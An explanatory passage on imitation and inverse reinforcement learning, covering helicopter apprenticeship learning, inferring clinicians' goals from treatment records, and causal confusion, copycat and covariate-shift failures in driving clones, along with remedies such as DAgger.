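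The loops in the estimated path were rounder and more regular than the ones the pilot flew, although nobody had programmed in a rule that loops should be round. This is the same clean-up effect, applied to the path instead of individual control movements. But if the pilot always made his loops too narrow, the estimate of his intended path would have narrow loops too.

### The helicopter and the pilot compared

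The helicopter flew the tic-toc on its first attempt with the new path. It also flew two complete airshows, each a rapid sequence of ten or more maneuvers. Data from its own flights further improved the physics model, which cut the helicopter's average distance from the intended path in one airshow from 3.29 meters to 1.75.

Coates and colleagues write that the helicopter outperformed the pilot's demonstrations in every case, and the pilot agreed that it flew better than he had. Their evidence is mainly plots in which the computer's flights lie closer to the estimated path than his do. That path was estimated from his flights, but the computer was built to follow it and he never saw it, so the comparison somewhat favors the computer. Scores from independent aerobatics judges would have been a stronger test. Still, the pilot was well placed to say whether the helicopter was doing what he had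 been trying to do.

By design, the result doesn't closely match any particular flight. It leaves out the pilot's drift and uneven timing, and it can respond to trouble in ways he never demonstrated. During one tic-toc, wind pushed the helicopter so far out of position that it had to turn 90 degrees to get back, which it did. The flight-simulator clones often failed once they left the situations in their recordings, but the helicopter could recover because it had a place to return to and a model of how to get there. Twenty times a second, it calculated the best control movements for the next two seconds from wherever it was.

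An even clearer case is chaos, in which the helicopter flips over and over while spinning about its vertical axis. Many pilots consider it the hardest maneuver. The team needed no demonstration of chaos and used recordings of ordinary flips instead. They removed the direction of the nose from both the physics model and the reward function, so that only the tilt of the rotor mattered, and had the helicopter spin at 320 degrees per second. The aim of the flip carried over to chaos, but a clone trained to predict the pilot's movements in ordinary flips could not have flown it, because chaos requires quite different control movements as the helicopter's front and back keep changing places.

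The team also taught the helicopter to land without engine power, an emergency procedure called auto-rotation. Air rushing up through the rotor keeps it spinning during the descent, and the pilot uses the energy stored in the rotor to slow the helicopter just above the ground. All 25 test landings were gentle and caused no damage. The researchers based the slowing-down phase on the pilot's best demonstration instead of combining several flights, and stretched it out so that the helicopter would end with no forward speed.

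### What the engineers supplied

The university's announcement, *Stanford's 'autonomous' helicopters teach themselves to fly* (2008), credits the helicopters with learning by watching a human pilot. The team's papers show how much else went into the system:

- **Features and their weights.** The engineers decided what the reward function should measure. They also chose the weights by hand, which for the 2006 flips took about an hour in a simulator.
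- **The physics model.** They chose the form of the equations and which effects to leave out. The numbers in the equations came from flight data, including 20 minutes in which the pilot moved the controls specifically to show how the helicopter responds.
- **Knowledge of the maneuvers.** They told the program that flips, rolls and tic-tocs should stay in one place, that loops should lie in a vertical plane, and that the "hurricane", a fast backward funnel, should lie in a horizontal one.
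- **The choice of demonstrations.** They discarded the weaker half of the recordings, and this required someone who could tell good flying from bad.

The pilot also supplied some of this in words. The program treated his advice as another noisy observation of the path, with a setting for how much weight to give it. For instance, a helicopter cannot stay exactly in place during a flip, so the program allowed some movement. *Apprenticeship Learning for Helicopter Control*, the team's overview of the project, calls such prior knowledge a key component of the approach.

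The engineers got the intended path from the recordings, having been unable to write it themselves. They learned much less about the pilot's priorities, such as how much height he would give up to keep the right angle. Abbeel and colleagues found in 2010 that a fairly wide range of reward functions worked well, probably because the helicopter could follow the estimated path almost exactly. When a controller can meet all its targets at once, their relative priority hardly matters, so the helicopter flew superbly without anyone having to learn the pilot's priorities.

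### From flight paths to language models

Later researchers relaxed many of the early assumptions. Arora and Doshi (2018) survey methods for cases in which the program sees only part of what the expert does, lacks a complete model of the task, or has to explain behavior that follows several reward functions. Other methods replace the weighted sum of features with a more flexible function, so engineers don't have to choose every feature in advance. Computation still grows quickly with the size of the problem.

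A related approach infers the reward function from people's comparisons instead of their demonstrations. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind taught a simulated robot to do a backflip by repeatedly asking a person which of two short clips looked better. They assumed that the person prefers clip $A$ to clip $B$ with probability

$$\frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}}$$

where $r$ is the total reward of a clip. This is Ziebart's formula with only two paths to choose from, and it allows for mistakes in the same way. A comparison has the advantage that the person need not be able to do a backflip.

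Companies adopted the same idea to train chatbots. A language model first learns to predict text, and *post-training* then turns it into a useful assistant. Part of post-training is behavioral cloning on answers written by people. Another part usually fits a reward function to people's judgments of which answers are better, then trains the model to earn that reward. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) reviews this area from the standpoint of inverse reinforcement learning. When a program can check the work, for example by running tests on code, developers can reward correct results directly. Inferring a reward function is most useful when nobody can write down what counts as good performance, which was also Abbeel and Ng's reason for using it on driving.

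The judgments used in post-training normally come from many people. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for InstructGPT, the 2022 model that preceded ChatGPT, so a reward function fitted to their pooled comparisons describes the group. The Stanford team had a single expert, who could watch the helicopter fly and say whether it was doing what he had meant to do.

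## Doctors' treatment records and the goals behind them

Unlike the Stanford team, a hospital that trains a model on a doctor's old records may have only her choices to learn from, and very different goals can lead to the same choices.

Suppose a doctor orders a scan whenever a patient's true risk of a certain disease is above 2 percent. The scan always finds the disease if it is there, so she is weighing the cost of a scan, $c$, against the harm of a missed case, $m$. If $p$ is the true risk and she overestimates risks by a factor of $k$, she orders the scan when

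$$k\,p\,m > c, \quad \text{or} \quad p > \frac{c}{k\,m}$$

Her cutoff is 2 percent, so $k$ times $m$ must equal 50 times the cost of a scan. If her risk estimates are right, $k$ is 1 and she considers a missed case as bad as 50 scans. If she overestimates risk fivefold, she mistakes a 2 percent risk for a 10 percent one and considers a missed case only as bad as 10 scans. If she halves every risk, she considers a missed case as bad as 100 scans. All three accounts fit every choice she has made.

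The accounts differ once the hospital shows her an accurate risk for each patient and she acts on it:

| True risk | Choice in her records | With accurate risks, if a miss counts as 50 scans | With accurate risks, if a miss counts as 10 scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | No scan | No scan | No scan |
| 5% | Scan | Scan | No scan |
| 12% | Scan | Scan | Scan |

A clone trained to predict the doctor's recorded choices will scan the patient with a 5 percent risk, which is correct if the goal is to copy those choices. But if she considers a missed case as bad as 10 scans, that scan is a mistake by her own standards, and she orders it only because she overestimates the risk. The clean-up effect does not remove this error because it is systematic.

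A program that infers her reward function can repeat the same mistake even if it has better information about risk. If it assumes that her estimates are right, it will conclude that she considers a miss as bad as 50 scans. It will then apply that ratio to accurate risks and scan everyone above 2 percent, although she would have wanted it to start at 10 percent.

### Goals that lead to the same behavior

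Even if a doctor never errs, her treatment records only partly determine what her goals are. Ng and Russell pointed out in 2000 that a reward function can be zero everywhere, and such a function fits her records perfectly because it makes every choice equally good. Doubling all her rewards, or adding the same amount to each, also leaves her choices unchanged, but this ambiguity is harmless because her order of preference stays the same.

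Reward shaping is harder to spot. Ng, Daishi Harada and Russell showed in 1999 that one can add a certain kind of bonus to any reward function without changing which behavior is best. Give each situation $s$ a score $\Phi(s)$, and each time the patient moves from situation $s$ to situation $s'$, add

$$\gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor, as before. If $\Phi$ scores blood pressure, the doctor gains when it improves and loses when it worsens. Over the whole course of treatment the gains and losses cancel:

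$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \big(\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big) = -\Phi(s_0)$$

Only the patient's condition on arrival, $s_0$, is left, which the doctor cannot control. So a doctor who cares only about survival and one who also takes pleasure in every improved reading will treat patients identically if both plan perfectly. A machine that optimizes either reward function will do equally well. But a researcher who reads the inferred rewards as a list of the doctor's priorities may conclude that the doctor values good readings for their own sake.

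### Why the simplest explanation may be wrong

Real doctors make mistakes, and allowing for mistakes greatly widens the range of goals that could explain their treatment records. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, model a person as a reward function $R$ and a *planner* $p$, which turns the reward function into a policy and contains all the person's skill and biases. An observer sees only the resulting policy, $\pi = p(R)$, and has to infer both $R$ and $p$ from it.

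Their first theorem is that every reward function fits every policy, given a suitable planner. The one-line proof uses a planner that ignores the reward function and always produces the policy $\pi$. Other researchers proved that, whatever a machine does on the doctor's behalf, there is a reward function consistent with her behavior under which the machine falls short of the best possible result by at least half the largest possible shortfall.

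Scientists usually deal with such a surplus of explanations by preferring simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, and they find that absurd explanations of the doctor are among the simplest:

- She wants nothing, and orders scans out of pure habit.
- She wants only to do whatever she in fact does in each situation, and does it perfectly.
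- She hates whatever she does in each situation, and always picks the action she likes least.

Any explanation that fits must contain the doctor's policy, because running the planner on the reward function produces that policy. So no explanation can be much shorter than the policy. Each of the three absurd explanations consists of the policy plus a few lines of code, so all three are close to the minimum length.

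Reversing a sensible explanation is just as simple. Suppose a doctor wants to catch disease and is fairly good at it. A program can flip the sign of the reward function and reverse the planner's aim, so that it describes a doctor who wants to miss cases and is remarkably bad at missing them. The two explanations are about equally long, but they imply opposite actions for a machine designed to help her.

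Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible explanation is longer than the absurd ones. A realistic planner would have to include the exact size of each bias. In one experiment, how much people would pay for goods depended on the last digits of their social security numbers, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about which choices are rational, so the observer has to supply judgments that are not in the behavior. All these results assume a reasonable programming language, since someone could design one in which the sensible explanation is the shortest.

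Armstrong and Mindermann argue that people can dismiss the disease-loving doctor only because they share assumptions about what others want and how they err, which the paper calls *normative assumptions*. Observation alone does not supply these assumptions. The scan example is harder to settle than the absurd cases because counting a missed case as 50 scans and counting it as 10 are both sensible. The explanation in which the doctor's estimates are accurate is simpler, since it needs no figure for her bias, but that is no reason to think her estimates are accurate.

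### Assuming a model of human error

Researchers therefore have to assume something about how people make mistakes. They usually assume that people choose better actions more often but sometimes slip. Under that assumption, they mistake a doctor who consistently overestimates risk for one who strongly dislikes missing cases.

*Misspecification*, a gap between the assumed model of behavior and the real one, is the subject of Skalse and Abate's *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) and *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024). In the scan example, the inferred value of a missed case is wrong by exactly the factor that the observer overlooks. Small errors can also build up over time. Suppose a doctor is just willing to prescribe a drug whose side effects count as 1 today and whose benefit comes in ten years. If she discounts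 the future by 3 percent a year, the benefit must be worth about 1.4 to her, and at 10 percent, about 2.9. An observer who mistakes one rate for the other will infer about half or twice the value she places on her patients' later health.

In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) simulated people with biases such as shortsightedness, optimism and an exaggerated sense of control. The simulated people acted in small random decision problems, and a program inferred which of 64 reward functions each was pursuing. When the program treated a biased person as rational apart from random slips, its conclusions could be worse than its initial guess, made before it had any data on the person's behavior.

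It often did much better when it assumed the right kind of bias, even if it had the strength wrong. This suggests that knowing the doctor overestimates risk would help even someone unsure whether she does so threefold or fivefold.

Chan and colleagues also found that a biased person's behavior can reveal more about their goals than a rational person's, provided the program models the bias correctly. In a simulated highway merge, a driver who planned seven steps ahead behaved in much the same way under all four reward functions, so his behavior revealed almost nothing about which one he had. A driver who planned only three steps ahead went off the road to overtake when speed mattered enough to him, and otherwise merged normally. His behavior provided about half the information needed to identify his reward function. The finding is encouraging in principle, but the program used the exact number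 of steps the driver planned ahead, and nobody knows the equivalent for a real doctor.

### Learning the errors from data

A program might instead learn a person's biases along with their goals. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and still misses the deadline. A program that doesn't account for people's tendency to underestimate such tasks might infer that the student likes losing sleep.

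Because of Armstrong and Mindermann's result, Shah and colleagues had to make assumptions. They assumed that a person plans the same way in similar tasks, and either that the person is close to rational or that the researchers already know what the person wants in some of the tasks. They trained a neural network to imitate the person's planning by predicting the person's moves from a map and a set of rewards. They then worked backward through the network to find the rewards that best explained the person's moves on other maps.

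They tested this on 12 simulated people moving around small grids with rewards in seven squares. One was fully rational, five had biases such as overconfidence or giving in to nearby temptations, and the other six were versions of these with random slips added. The score was the share of the available reward that a perfect planner would collect by pursuing the inferred goals.

| What the program assumed | Average score |
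|---|---|
| The person is perfectly rational | 67% |
| The person is rational apart from random slips | 80% |
| Learned planner, with some goals known in advance | 90% |
| Learned planner, starting from a rational one | 86% |
| Learned planner, with neither | 3% |

Learning the biases was better on average than assuming there were none, but the neural network planned inaccurately, which lowered its scores considerably. When Shah and colleagues replaced it with an exact planner that assumed rationality, the scores for the six people without random slips were between 87 and 99 percent, higher than learning achieved for any of them. The exact planner did very badly with some of the people who slipped at random, scoring under 10 percent for two of them. At least on these grids, a simple but wrong assumption worked better than a flexible model for people with steady biases and few slips.

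The program in the last row of the table learned almost nothing about what the simulated people wanted, yet it predicted their actions best. When the researchers kept the rewards but moved the walls, it predicted 72 percent of the rational person's moves, against 64 percent for the version that had started from a rational planner. Accurate prediction is therefore poor evidence that a model has found the right goals, even when the test uses new situations.

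### Changing the situation, or asking

Watching a perfectly rational person in many different settings can reveal a good deal about their goals. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 2016 result by Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh showing that an observer who sees the best behavior under every possible set of consequences can identify the reward function, up to harmless changes of scale. If the person makes mistakes, observing them in many settings may not be enough to identify their goals.

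If the price of a scan halves, the doctor's cutoff falls from 2 percent to 1 percent, whether she considers a missed case as bad as the cost of 50 scans at the old price or 10. Records from a hundred hospitals with different prices would still reveal only $k$ times $m$. To separate $k$ from $m$, her beliefs about risk have to change while her goals stay the same, as happens when she gets the accurate figures. A hospital unintentionally runs this experiment when it introduces a risk calculator. If her cutoff rises from 2 percent to 10 percent, she had probably been overestimating risk. If it stays at 2 percent, her estimates may have been right all along, or she may not trust the calculator.

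The hospital could also ask the doctor how many scans a missed case is worth, but that is hard to answer. Her answer also may not match how she makes decisions, just as the shoppers denied that the position of the stockings had influenced them. Chan and colleagues use simulations partly because researchers who misunderstand the biases in what people report about their goals have no true answer to check an inference against.

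It is easier to ask her how likely she thinks the disease is in each patient. If she keeps writing down 10 percent for patients whose true risk is 2 percent, the hospital can estimate $k$ and then infer $m$ from her choices. This works only if she acts on the number she writes down. It requires only one extra entry in each record, made at the time of the decision, but ordinary treatment records rarely include it.

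### Telling overreaction from impatience

Real medical records usually don't state the doctor's goal, so researchers must make an assumption about either her goal or her rationality to estimate the other. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning assumes how rational the doctor is and infers her goal. In *Inverse Decision Modeling*, Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar (2021) instead specified the goal and inferred how the doctor's behavior fell short of it.

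They first tried this on simulated diagnosticians, who could order another test or announce a diagnosis. A diagnostician lost 1 point for each test, gained 10 for a correct diagnosis and lost 36 for a wrong one. Half the patients were ill and each test was right 70 percent of the time, so two positive results meant about an 84 percent chance of disease and three meant about 93 percent. An unbiased diagnostician waited for three positive results before announcing the disease. Two biased diagnosticians announced it after two, one because it read too much into each result and the other because it read the results correctly but settled for less certainty.

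Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning could not tell the two diagnosticians apart. It estimated that one counted a wrong diagnosis as 2.7 times as important as a correct one and the other 2.6 times, a difference well within the margin of error. The true figure for both was 3.6. Once the researchers supplied that figure, their method correctly identified which diagnostician overreacted and which was too easily satisfied. This matters to a hospital because better risk figures would help someone who misreads tests but not someone who reads them correctly and stops too soon.

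Jarrett and colleagues then applied the method to 1,737 people in the Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative, a study that recorded patients' condition every six months. The decision was whether to order a brain MRI. The researchers set a penalty of 1 point for a scan and a reward of 2.5 points for becoming more than 90 percent certain of the patient's condition. They then estimated the clinicians' optimism, which in this model means overestimating how informative tests are. The optimism score was about 0.26 for patients overall, but close to zero for women, patients over 75 and carriers of a gene variant that raises the risk of Alzheimer's.

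The only check was that this caution fits medical knowledge about who is at risk. This is weak support because the result depends on the goal the researchers chose. If clinicians think a firm diagnosis is worth more or less in an 80-year-old than in a 60-year-old, that will appear in the results as a difference in optimism. The patients had also joined a research study, so the decisions to scan them may not reflect ordinary practice. The estimates also describe clinicians as a group, not individually.

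### Liver transplants and a check against history

Hüyük, Jarrett and van der Schaar (2021), in *Inverse Contextual Bandits*, had a better check. They used American liver transplant records from 1995 to 2020. For each available liver, the records show who was on the waiting list and who received it. The researchers described each possible pairing of patient and liver with eight features, such as the patient's age, blood test results and whether the blood types matched. They assumed that the decision-makers scored pairings with a weighted sum of these features, and they let the weights change over the years because medical practice changes.

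In 2000 the two least important features were blood measures: creatinine, which reflects kidney function, and INR, which reflects how slowly blood clots. Both became much more important over the following years, less important toward the end of the decade, and more important again from 2015. These shifts closely match the history of transplant policy, though the program was not given the dates of the policy changes. In 2002 the United States introduced MELD, a score that ranks patients by the severity of their liver disease and gives heavy weight to those two measures. Doctors then increasingly obtained exceptions for patients whose condition the score did not reflect, until a 2015 rule limited how much priority an exception could give.

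Bilirubin, the third blood measure in the score, fits the pattern less well because it did not gain importance until about 2008. Hüyük and colleagues suggest that this is because the score gives it less weight, but they came up with that explanation after seeing the result.

The researchers also tested their two methods on simulated decision-makers whose true weights were known, using data on real patients and livers. Some of these decision-makers learned as they went, and one partly forgot what it had learned. For each type, the better of the two methods estimated the changing weights with an average error between 0.12 and 0.15, compared with between 0.15 and 0.26 for a standard method that assumes fixed goals.

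This is good evidence that a program can recover from choices alone which facts influenced decisions and when their influence changed, but much weaker evidence about what anyone wanted. A surgeon who thinks the MELD score is unfair but follows the rules leaves the same records as one who believes in it. Hüyük and colleagues accept this, and write that they do not claim to identify a decision-maker's "real intentions". The records also combine a whole country's decisions, so they cannot show whether a particular surgeon resisted the new score.

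### Treating disagreement as error

Bovenzi, Carmel and colleagues (2024), in *Pruning the Path to Optimal Care*, assumed instead that a clinician who departs far from what colleagues would do is probably making a mistake. Their data came from intensive care at a Boston hospital between 2008 and 2019 and covered 4,488 patients with dangerously low blood pressure and 6,224 with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

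The researchers sorted patients' vital signs and test results into 200 typical conditions and used Ziebart's maximum entropy method to infer a reward for each, meaning how desirable the clinicians found it. They then scored each patient's treatment by how far the chosen actions fell short of the best available ones under those rewards. They discarded the half of the cases with the worst scores and inferred the rewards again from the rest.

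In the second round, the conditions the model rated worst looked more clearly dangerous. For example, among patients with low blood pressure, the average level of one liver enzyme in the 25 lowest-rated conditions was about twice as high as in the first round. For this group, the revised model also implied that Black patients stood to gain more from the consensus treatment than white patients. The researchers found no such difference for sepsis, possibly because its treatment guidelines are clearer.

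When the researchers checked outcomes, patients whose treatment they had discarded as poor were no more or less likely to die in the hospital than the others. This does not prove that the treatment was good, since sicker patients may have received different care, and Bovenzi and colleagues point out that survival is only one outcome. But it leaves little reason to equate unusual treatment with bad treatment. Because the method treats the consensus as correct, it keeps any bad habit that the whole unit shares. It also discards a doctor's case as an error when she departs from the consensus because she has noticed something that is not in the chart. A clone of that doctor would then be trained without many of the decisions in which she differed from her colleagues.

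## Driving from recordings and learning the wrong cue

Extra information in a recording can mislead a clone of a driver, just as a clone of a doctor can go wrong when the chart leaves out something she noticed. Suppose a car has a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. A clone trained on video that includes the dashboard can predict the driver's braking almost perfectly from the light alone. If it learns to rely on the light, it won't brake for a pedestrian the driver would have stopped for, because when the clone is driving, the light comes on only after it brakes.

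This example comes from *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2019), by de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine. They imagine two clones with the same design. The first sees the whole view from the driver's seat, and the second sees the same view with the dashboard blocked. Both predict the recorded braking well, but only the second drives well.

The usual check does not catch the mistake. Builders hold back some of the recordings and test whether the clone predicts the driver's actions in them. The driver is still the one braking in those recordings, so the light comes on at the right moments and the clone scores well.

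The trouble lies in the difference between seeing that the light is on and switching it on:

$$P(\text{brake} \mid \text{light on}) \approx 1 \qquad\quad P(\text{brake} \mid do(\text{light on})) = P(\text{brake})$$

The expression on the left is how often the driver brakes in frames where the light is on. The $do$ on the right means that somebody has switched the light on by other means, such as rewiring the dashboard. If she brakes in 10 percent of all frames, she will still brake in 10 percent after the rewiring, because the light does not influence her. Cloning estimates the quantity on the left, but the quantity on the right matters once the clone is driving, because its own actions then control the light. De Haan and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, a model can get quantities like the one on the right correct only if it has identified which inputs cause the expert's actions.

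### More input, worse driving

De Haan and colleagues tested this on five standard tasks: driving an underpowered car up a hill, making a simulated one-legged robot hop, and playing the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. They trained one set of clones on the ordinary inputs and another on the same inputs plus the expert's previous action, which in the Atari games appeared as a small number in the corner of the screen. The demonstrations were computer-generated, so human carelessness did not affect the results.

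All the clones predicted held-back demonstrations almost perfectly. With more data, the clones with ordinary inputs came close to the expert's score. Those with the extra input needed many more demonstrations to do as well, or never did. In Pong, the clone with the extra input predicted the expert's moves better but played worse.

De Haan and colleagues also cite Wang and others' results on driving in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. Only one of the two clones received a record of where the car had been.

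| | Prediction error on held-back recordings | Distance driven | Interventions | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the car's past positions | 0.83 | 145 | 2.9 | 6.5 |
| Without them | 0.99 | 269 | 1.3 | 3.4 |

The collision counts varied widely, but the clone with less information drove nearly twice as far. A builder who chose the clone that better predicted the driver would have picked the one that drove worse.

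The proposed remedy has two stages. The first trains a single network to act on any selection of the inputs. With $n$ inputs there are $2^n$ selections. For each training example, the program picks a selection at random, sets the inputs outside it to zero and gives the network a record of which inputs were kept. The trained network can then act as many different clones, some of which use the misleading input and some of which do not.

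The second stage finds which selection of inputs works. One way is to let the clones drive and record their total scores. The program fits a weight to each input, and the weight rises if runs that used the input went well. It then favors selections with high total weight. This avoids trying every selection, of which there are about a billion for 30 inputs. The other way is to ask the expert what to do in the situations where the clones disagree most.

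After a few dozen trial runs, the clones on the hill and hopping tasks performed nearly as well as clones that had never seen the extra input. Trial runs also helped in all three Atari games. In Pong, the method correctly identified the ball and paddles as causes and the number in the corner as irrelevant. Asking the expert worked on the two simpler tasks but not on the Atari games, probably because agreement with the expert only roughly predicts the score. However, trial runs require a score, which the recordings lack.

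Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023) use neither the score nor the expert's answers in *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*. They start each demonstration from randomly chosen conditions, and they hide an input from the clone if no feature of those conditions is statistically related to both that input and what the expert does next. They have shown this only on two small control problems, and the method requires new demonstrations whose starting conditions the researchers can set.

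### Repeating the last action

The most common misleading cue is the expert's previous action. People seldom change what they are doing from one fraction of a second to the next, so the last action predicts the next one very well.

A recording might have 1,000 frames, each marked "brake" or "accelerate", with the driver doing the same thing as in the previous frame in 950 of them. A policy that always repeats the previous action would predict 95 percent of the frames correctly, missing only the 50 in which the driver switched between braking and accelerating. If that policy controlled the car, it would never set off from a stop with the brake on, and once accelerating it would never stop.

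A policy that responds to the road and is right in 90 percent of frames may drive much better, since many of its errors could be starting half a second late. But the policy that repeats the previous action scores higher in cloning. If each policy gives the action it predicts a probability equal to its success rate, the log-probabilities add up to about −199 for repeating and −325 for responding to the road. A trained model can use both sources of information, but repeating accounts for most of the score.

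Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020) call this the *copycat problem* in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*. It arises even when the clone doesn't receive the previous action as input. Builders supply several recent video frames because a single frame doesn't show how fast other cars are moving. From two frames, the model can work out what the driver just did.

They looked for the problem in six simulated robots by measuring how well a small network could predict each action from the nine before it. In every task, the clones were more predictable than the expert. For a simulated humanoid, the error in predicting the clone's actions was almost 40 times smaller than the error in predicting the expert's. Clones that were much more predictable than their expert also tended to perform worse. One two-legged walker fell over because it kept its right knee straight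 when it should have bent it, and some clones of a running robot never began to move.

Their remedy trains a second network, the adversary, to recover the previous action from the clone's internal representation of the scene. The clone learns to prevent this while still predicting the next action. Removing everything about the previous action would also remove information the clone needs, because the previous action is usually the right next action too. The adversary therefore receives the next action as an input, so the clone is penalized only for information about the previous action that the next action doesn't already provide. The method improved performance on a variety of tasks, and it needs only the original recordings, so a company could use it after the expert has left.

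*Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (Codevilla, López and colleagues, 2019) reports a failure closely related to the copycat problem in a clone that drove in CARLA, a realistic city simulator. The clone received one camera image and the car's speed. A car standing still, for example at a red light, is nearly always still standing a moment later, so the clone learned to associate zero speed with not accelerating. It stopped too often and had trouble starting again. The paper calls this the *inertia problem*.

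The clones learned from 2, 10, 50 or 100 hours of driving by a program that knew the exact position of every car and pedestrian. With more training data, a larger share of test drives failed because the car stayed stopped, and in most conditions 10 hours gave the best results. The extra hours were mostly ordinary driving, which strengthened the clones' association between being stopped and staying stopped.

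To weaken that link, they trained the network to estimate the car's speed from the image as well as choose an action. This encourages it to use visual signs of how fast the car should be going, such as a clear road or a green light, though some clones still got stuck. In a town and weather that the clone had not seen in training, the share of successful drives rose from 66 to 90 percent on empty streets and from 13 to 24 percent in dense traffic. In regular traffic it barely changed, from 54 to 56 percent.

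Codevilla and colleagues also compared two clones trained on the same recordings of the same driver, differing only in the random numbers used in training. One was prone to hitting the car in front, while the other often stopped for no reason. A trait that changes when the builder retrains the model on the same data can't have come from the expert, even if it makes one clone look reckless and another timid.

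### How small errors grow

Long before anyone wrote about causal confusion, builders of self-driving vehicles knew that a clone can predict a driver's actions well and still leave the road. In the late 1980s Dean Pomerleau of Carnegie Mellon University built ALVINN, a neural network that steered a van from camera images. Good drivers stay near the middle of the lane, so recordings of them rarely show how to get back from the edge. To supply the missing examples, Pomerleau shifted and rotated the recorded images as if the van had drifted, and calculated how a driver would have steered in each case.

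The flight-simulator clones were brittle for the same reason. A small error takes the clone into a situation slightly unlike those in the recordings, where it is more likely to err again, and each error takes it further away. The clone's own actions thus cause covariate shift. Santana adds that the demonstrations may contain imperfections, which can lead even a perfect imitator into situations the expert never meant to enter.

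Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell worked out in 2010 how bad this can get. Suppose the clone errs with probability $\varepsilon$ at each step in situations like those the expert visited, and a drive has $T$ steps. In the worst case, the clone never recovers from its first error and gets every later step wrong. The chance that the first error comes at any particular step is at most $\varepsilon$, and it can spoil at most $T$ steps. Adding this up over $T$ steps gives

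$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\varepsilon$$

Here $J$ is the total expected cost of a drive, with a cost of at most 1 per step, for the clone $\hat\pi$ and the expert $\pi^*$. A one-minute drive with ten decisions a second has $T = 600$. At an error rate of one in a thousand, the clone would make 0.6 errors per drive if errors had no effect on later situations. The bound allows for 360. For a two-minute drive, the bound is 1,440, which is more than the 1,200 steps in the drive, so it no longer limits the clone's cost.

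A year later, Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Bagnell published a remedy called DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation":

1. Train a clone on the expert's recordings.
2. Let the clone drive, and record the situations it gets into.
3. Ask the expert what to do in each of those situations.
4. Add the answers to the training data, train again, and return to step 2.

The clone now learns from the situations that its own errors create, and the bound improves to

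$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + u\,T\varepsilon$$

where $u$ is the most that a single wrong action can cost if the expert takes over immediately afterward. If the cost simply counts the steps on which the clone and the expert disagree, $u$ is 1 and the one-minute drive has at most 0.6 errors. In this formula, $\varepsilon$ is the error rate in situations the clone reaches, which may be harder to keep at one in a thousand.

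DAgger needs an expert who is available and can answer. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, point out that this is awkward for a driver, who must say from moment to moment how to steer a car that isn't responding to the answers. Shiraz's trainers had an easier job because they took over the controls when the simulated autopilot went wrong.

Later theory has made the quadratic bound look less worrying. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Dylan Foster, Adam Block and Dipendra Misra, 2024) studied clones trained to maximize log-probability, as in the insurance example, with a model that can represent the expert's policy exactly. It found that if the expert always does the same thing in the same situation, the loss need grow only in proportion to the length of the task, and that asking the expert further questions cannot improve on this without further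 assumptions about the policy. The result does not help with experts who make mistakes, for whom Sriraman and colleagues showed that the number of recordings needed can grow exponentially. It also does not apply to a clone that lacks some of the expert's information.

### Causal confusion or covariate shift?

Spencer and colleagues attribute the failures in de Haan's experiments to limited data, or to a model unable to represent the expert's policy, rather than to causality. A true confounder is a hidden variable that affects both the inputs and the expert's action, and those experiments had none, because the clone with the extra input received everything the expert saw. With unlimited data covering every kind of situation, the clone would learn to ignore the brake light, since some frames would show the light on while the driver wasn't braking. A clone with either limitation has to make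 some errors, and it relies on a cue that predicts well in the recordings but is part of a feedback loop. Once it brakes by mistake, the brake light comes on, and the clone keeps braking in response.

They also reran common tests with better training. With 25 demonstrations, plain cloning matched the expert exactly at balancing a pole and scored 4,605 against the expert's 4,487 in a simulated running task. On a four-legged robot, it scored only 3,353 against 4,186. Cloning also performed reasonably when they repeated experiments in which de Haan and others had reported poor results. This suggests that part of the reported damage came from poor training.

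But the argument depends on data that cover every kind of situation, and ordinary driving doesn't provide them. In a car with a working brake light, no frame shows the light on with the brake off. A thousand more hours from the same driver would not separate the two, and Codevilla's extra hours made the inertia problem worse. Someone with only a fixed set of recordings faces the same problem whichever name for it is right.

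The choice of name matters more for the remedy. If the trouble is a wrong cause, the builder should find the misleading input and remove it. If it is covariate shift, the builder should correct the mismatch between situations. Spencer and colleagues propose to run the clone in a simulator, see which situations it reaches, and give each recorded decision the weight

$$\frac{\rho_{\text{clone}}(s)}{\rho_{\text{expert}}(s)}$$

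where $\rho(s)$ is how often the clone or the expert is in situation $s$. Decisions the expert made in situations the clone often gets into then count for more. The errors grow only in proportion to $T$, without further questions to the expert, provided that the expert at least occasionally visited every situation the clone reaches. They prove this but do not show that it beats plain cloning in practice, because they considered the available tests too easy to reveal a difference.

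Both sides agree that cloning can fail even with unlimited data when the expert acts on something the clone cannot see.

Builders still run into this problem. In *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026), by Guo, Dong and colleagues, a person takes over whenever a robot makes a mistake, and a small network learns to correct the robot's planned actions. The correction is the person's action minus the planned action. If the network receives the planned action as an input, it can cancel the plan by copying it with the sign reversed, and then has to learn the person's whole action from a handful of takeovers. In a simulated task of placing a soft pad, the robot succeeded 57.5 percent of the time without correction, 95 percent with a network that did not receive the planned action, and 40 percent with one that did.

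Guo and colleagues call this causal confusion and prove that more data will not remove the shortcut. But their proof also fits the rival account, because it shows that the network with the extra input faces the same problem as a clone trained from scratch, and such a clone might succeed if there were enough takeovers.

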